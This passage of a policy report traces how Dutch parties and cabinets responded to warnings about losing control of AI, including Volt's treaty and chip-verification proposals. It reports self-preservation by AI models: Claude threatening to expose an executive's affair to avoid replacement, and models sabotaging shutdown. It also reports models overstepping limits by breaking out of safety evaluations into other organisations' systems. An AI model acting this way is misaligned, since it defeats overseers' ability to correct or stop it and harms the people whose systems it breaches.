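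The WRR has the best-documented connection to the motion, because the motion cites it and the January debate was about its report. Dekker-Abdulaziz chaired that debate and heard Rajkowski's proposal there, so she could have taken the idea of alignment from Rajkowski without speaking to ERO. If ERO influenced the motion, it may have done so indirectly, by briefing Rajkowski or van Raan before January.

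Rajkowski's later work gives little sign that ERO's public debate featuring Stuart Russell changed her priorities. Before the debate, she had asked how to build human values into advanced AI. In June 2024, a letter about loss of control prompted her to ask questions, but they were about inequality, disinformation, supervision and an AI factory. That was an obvious moment to raise loss of control if the debate had made a lasting impression on her.

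## How have Dutch parties and cabinets responded to warnings about losing control of AI?

Rajkowski's questions of June 2024 did not mention loss of control, but GroenLinks-PvdA, the largest party on the left, had already asked the cabinet about AI that matches or surpasses people. In January 2024 the cabinet had published a vision on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that reasons, plans and learns across many domains at or above human level. GroenLinks-PvdA found this part too vague. In February its members asked what the Netherlands was doing about AGI and whether the cabinet was drawing up a strategy.

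The reply did not come until 27 June. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the state secretary answered that scientists agreed AGI did not yet exist but disagreed about whether and when it would. The state secretary announced no strategy but said the cabinet would follow developments closely. If a model showed signs of AGI, the dangers could count as "systemic risks" under the AI Act, and the Act's duties for such models would then apply, including testing whether the model's safety mechanisms can be bypassed.

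GroenLinks-PvdA members also argued for far-reaching regulation of the market behind AI models before making full use of AI's opportunities. But the government was already running trials with generative AI.

### Why did the cabinets go no further?

Advisers gave Dutch parties and cabinets little reason to act on warnings about losing control of AI. In 2024 the think tank HCSS called worries about superintelligence mainly a distraction. That December, the intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the counter-terrorism coordinator NCTV judged that AI gaining control over people was "for now" no threat to national security. In their analysis, quoted in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (Nicolaï, 2026), they called the chance that it would affect national security "very small" and expected more trouble from people who deliberately misuse AI.

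The Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises the government on foreign policy, stressed democracy and power in its June 2025 advice. It recommended keeping the existing European rules and making sure they stopped large technology companies from gaining more power, while helping smaller European firms. The cabinet endorsed this in December 2025, in a reply published by the Tweede Kamer.

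None of this advice established that people will keep control of AI. HCSS judged priorities, and the security services forecast the next few years. The council's worry about power is compatible with ERO's position that companies should not decide alone how far AI should go.

In April 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for the digital economy, came closer to addressing loss of control. Zwinkels, an MP for the Christian Democratic CDA, had asked about AI assistants that make purchases or sign contracts on their own. Aerdts said she shared experts' concerns and warned that users could lose control over what an assistant does. She was thinking of hijacked accounts and leaked data, a much smaller loss of control than the one ERO fears.

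Aerdts relied mostly on the AI Act. It requires developers of assistants for sensitive uses, such as grading pupils, to reduce the risks, and if they cannot, nobody may use the assistant for that purpose. People must also be able to stop such a system. She wrote that far-reaching autonomy might create systemic risks in the general models these assistants run on. Beyond the law, she advised great restraint with experimental assistants such as OpenClaw.

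In June, the Tweede Kamer's committee on public expenditure asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point development would stop. Aerdts replied in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) that the AI Act bans some systems but sets no point at which development must stop. She expected AI's impact to grow "gradually but steadily", so the cabinet would watch what happened and adjust its policy.

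That expectation is the main point of disagreement with ERO. Watching and adjusting can work if dangerous abilities appear slowly enough for governments to react. Barten designed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty for a breakthrough that leaves no time to negotiate. Aerdts herself wrote that nobody could foresee exactly how the changes would unfold, which is a reason to prepare for rapid change as well.

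Leaving the matter to the AI Act also means leaving it largely to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Dutch supervision of the other systems the Act covers was still unfinished in April 2026, when the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) set out the cabinet's plans for it.

### Dassen's case for a line

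Laurens Dassen, the leader of the small pro-European party Volt, wanted governments to decide together when an AI system is too dangerous to develop. In June 2026 he set out seventeen proposals in a policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*. They include a tax on companies that replace staff with AI, compulsory insurance for AI companies and criminal liability for executives who knowingly ignore safety rules.

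Dassen accuses the Tweede Kamer of neglect. He counted 40 motions mainly about AI's opportunities, seven of which called for looser rules. Another 29 expressed some concern, but only eight of those called for regulation. Members tabled 916 motions on asylum in the same period. By his count, 54 of the 69 AI motions called for neither more nor less regulation, which suggests that members are more uninterested in regulation than opposed to it.

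The count, which runs to 15 May 2026, is rough. Dassen sorted the motions himself and dates the first one on AI to 2022. He probably left out many motions on algorithms, since he puts the recent average at around 25 motions a year, and the two debates of 28 March 2023 alone produced thirteen votes. He also does not separate motions that passed from those that failed.

Dassen begins his account of loss of control with a test by the AI company Anthropic, which had its model Claude organise a chief executive's email in a closed environment. Claude found messages showing that the executive was having an affair and planned to replace Claude with another system, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Dassen thinks Claude was pursuing the goal it had, not malfunctioning, and that along the way it developed the goal of staying in operation, which nobody had given it.

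Dassen gives the example of an AI that counts potatoes in a factory. It can only count them if it exists, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals because they help with almost any task. Dassen also cites an experiment in which eight of thirteen models tried to sabotage their own shutdown, and concludes that an emergency button would offer no guarantee. He asks what would happen with a system that runs the power grid if people cannot reliably switch off one that sorts email.

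The potato example shows why an AI might resist shutdown, but neither it nor a staged test can show how often real systems would. A staged test does show that the behaviour can occur outside a thought experiment.

Dassen is less clear about which danger worries him most. At one point he says the greatest risk is that people can make AI do whatever they want, which is a problem of misuse. Elsewhere he writes that the enemy is not necessarily the technology but the people behind it, and he spends many pages on jobs, elections, deepfakes and energy use. This breadth gives other parties more reasons to support him, but it also makes it easier for a minister to answer the parts about jobs and investment without addressing the treaty.

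### A coalition, a treaty and ASML

Dassen thinks national rules will not be enough, because developers will move to the country with the weakest ones. He wants the Netherlands to start with a coalition of middle powers. He argues that these countries are not racing for market share but would suffer if AI got out of control. They would agree on what nobody may develop and close their markets to technology that breaks the agreement. They would then try to bring in the United States and China.

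The coalition should ideally lead to a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. The treaty would keep out or ban the most dangerous AI systems, under international supervision. Dassen expects states to limit their own AI only if they can check that others do the same, so a separate proposal covers verification.

Here he thinks the Netherlands has an advantage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that manufacturers need for advanced AI chips. Dassen wants the government to start a research programme with ASML on several methods:

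- registers that record where advanced chips are and who controls them
- export rules that block access or attach verification conditions to the chips
- sensors and network monitors at data centres, or security features inside the chips, that could reveal large undeclared computing projects

International observers could then compare a country's declared use of computing power with its actual use, much as nuclear inspectors do. Dassen also sees a market for such technology worth several hundred billion euros.

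ASML gives the Netherlands bargaining power, but it makes chipmaking machines, not chips. The companies that design, manufacture and install chips would have to keep the registers and build in the security features, and most of them are outside the Netherlands. Even the chip measures in Dassen's plan therefore depend on foreign cooperation from the start.

### How close is this to ERO's treaty?

Both plans would restrict the most dangerous general-purpose AI and leave specialised systems alone. Dassen, for example, wants AI for cancer research to continue undisturbed. Both rely on inspecting data centres and keeping track of chips. Dassen also wants official institutes to test powerful models before companies release them, and would hold back development when policy cannot keep up with research.

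ERO's treaty needs at least the United States and China as signatories, whereas Dassen's coalition could begin without them. A coalition is easier to start, but until both countries join, it could only keep the products of the companies most likely to build dangerous AI out of its own markets, not stop the companies themselves.

ERO is more precise about what would trigger a restriction and who would decide on it. Dassen sets no threshold of training computation and does not say who would judge whether a system is too dangerous. His proposal is stronger on enforcement because it would close markets to banned technology, while ERO's preprint includes no penalty for a state that refuses to comply.

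Another problem with the nuclear model is that the existing treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other members from acquiring them. If an AI treaty copied that arrangement, the United States and China might keep the systems that Dassen fears most. ERO's pause, by contrast, would apply to every signatory.

Dassen mentions neither ERO nor its treaty. He cites The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, on insurance and criminal liability. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and proposals to track chips are common among people who work on AI treaties, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that he took anything from ERO.

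### The summer of 2026

On 12 June, while Dassen was finishing his paper, the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all users. The US decision turned the chamber's attention to AI access. On 16 June, Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the government to help create the conditions for leading AI models in Europe, including computing power, research and talent. The motion is about independence from other countries and does not mention safety.

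Developing leading AI models in Europe would fit poorly with Dassen's argument for a coalition of middle powers. He considers these countries suitable because they are outside the AI race, which Europe would then be joining. His paper has the same tension, since he also wants the Netherlands to join a European programme for very large AI computing centres, at an estimated cost of €600 million. He could reply that Europe needs its own AI to have any say over other countries' AI, but he would then have to explain why Europe would hold back once it had caught up.

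In a committee debate on 25 June, Dassen pressed the cabinet to act faster. Five days later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* (Aerdts, 2026), the state secretary rejected a separate council of ministers for AI because a ministerial taskforce already covered the subject. She also saw no need for an emergency European summit, and pointed to three AI summits planned for the autumn. The cabinet would use these to strengthen European autonomy, as Klos, Dassen, Martens-America and El Boujdaini had requested in a motion. Their motion was probably a later version of the one from 16 June, with more signatories.

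Dassen answered the same day with *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026), which called for an emergency summit of European leaders that summer. On 2 July he replaced it with *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026). In the new text, he dropped the deadline, asked the government only to urge António Costa, the president of the European Council, to hold an extra summit devoted to AI, and added security to the agenda alongside the economy and society. Neither text mentions loss of control or a treaty, and neither records a vote, so they are evidence of Dassen's priorities rather than the chamber's.

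D66, the party of Prime Minister Rob Jetten, also reacted mainly to the loss of access. Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026) put 23 questions to the cabinet in *Vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini*, most of them about dependence on American companies, computing power and investment. In question 20, they asked for a Dutch AI safety institute that could test advanced models itself, as the British institute does.

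Aerdts replied on 31 August in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026). Dassen wanted to work with like-minded "middle powers" to restrict advanced AI. Aerdts also wanted to work with them, but to secure access to it. The aims of the cabinet's *Internationale AI-strategie*, which she had sent to parliament in July, are prosperity, autonomy and safety.

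Aerdts also argued that freely available models were coming close to the most advanced ones, and that much of an AI system's ability comes from the technical infrastructure around the model. If so, a limit on training computation will miss some dangerous systems. This is a weakness in ERO's treaty, but the AI Act's computation threshold has the same weakness.

### More parties take up the warning

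News about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, brought the debate back to control. On 19 August, El Boujdaini and Zwinkels (2026) asked in *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini (D66) en Zwinkels (CDA)* about an incident that Anthropic had reported. A configuration error had given three of its models internet access during safety tests, and the models had then broken into the systems of three organisations on their own initiative. The two members asked whether any of these organisations were Dutch.

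In September Stoffer, an MP for the orthodox Protestant SGP, raised human extinction directly. He asked about two news reports. One was about a researcher who had left Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and the other was about an Anthropic employee who thought AI might wipe out humanity. The state secretary answered on 26 October, also on behalf of the minister of Justice and Security, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's* (Aerdts, 2026).

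Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked more detailed questions on 25 September. By then, OpenAI's models had broken out of a security evaluation and into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nicolaï asked whether this had led the cabinet to revise the security services' 2024 view, and whether national security law could deal with a danger that comes from an AI system's own behaviour rather than from a hostile state, criminal or terrorist.

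The incidents undermine the services' expectation that the danger would come mainly from people who misuse AI on purpose. They do not refute the conclusion the services based on that expectation, since breaking into computers falls far short of gaining control over people.

Concern about losing control of AI does not follow the usual left-right divide. The SGP and the Party for the Animals share it but agree on little else, and the CDA and D66 asked their questions together. The parties differ more over what the government should do. GroenLinks-PvdA wanted regulation before wide use, and Volt wants an international ban on the most dangerous systems. D66 wants to combine a safety institute with investment in European AI. The VVD has shown interest in AI's risks but has been wary of new duties, and it opposed the stricter motions on algorithms in 2023. That year, Volt proposed a motion for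 an analysis of AI's effects at each ministry. Prime Minister Mark Rutte, a VVD member, called the motion too bureaucratic. The chamber adopted it anyway, though Dassen complains that the cabinet answered with a general letter.

### Towards a Dutch safety institute

The cabinet moved furthest on the safety institute. By the summer, ministries were jointly studying an independent institute modelled on the British one. Aerdts wrote in August that the cabinet had already told members about this study in answers to El Boujdaini and Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA. The two had asked about reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. The answers date from 1 June (Van Weel and Aerdts, 2026), before the American export restrictions and the D66 questions, so neither can have prompted the study. Aerdts expected advice in September and would decide afterwards.

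A private organization, the Delta Instituut, was also developing an institute to inform politicians about AI's effects on society. The Delta Instituut works on a national plan for AI, and in June Aerdts said the national budget contained no money to carry out that plan.

On 17 September, Jetten supported creating a Dutch AI safety institute, as other European countries had done, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that he also wanted a group of European countries to move faster on international rules, and planned talks with like-minded partners at the United Nations the following week. This international plan resembles Dassen's coalition more than ERO's treaty, because it starts without the United States and China.

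Jetten spoke days after the newspaper *NRC* reported that the head of Anthropic wanted AI companies to slow down and that rivals agreed. That made it easier for a prime minister to ask for stricter rules, because he was no longer contradicting the industry.

On 6 November the cabinet presented a new vision on AI. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, describes a 28-page letter setting out the cabinet's aims to use AI's benefits, limit reliance on foreign powers and strengthen national security. *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (IO+, 2026) put the budget at €120 million, which has to pay for infrastructure and support for small businesses as well as safety. The cabinet's tone had changed since June, when Aerdts expected AI's impact to be gradual and steady. *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (Kabinet, 2026) opens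 with AI's "rapid and disruptive" development and describes the resulting change as already well under way.
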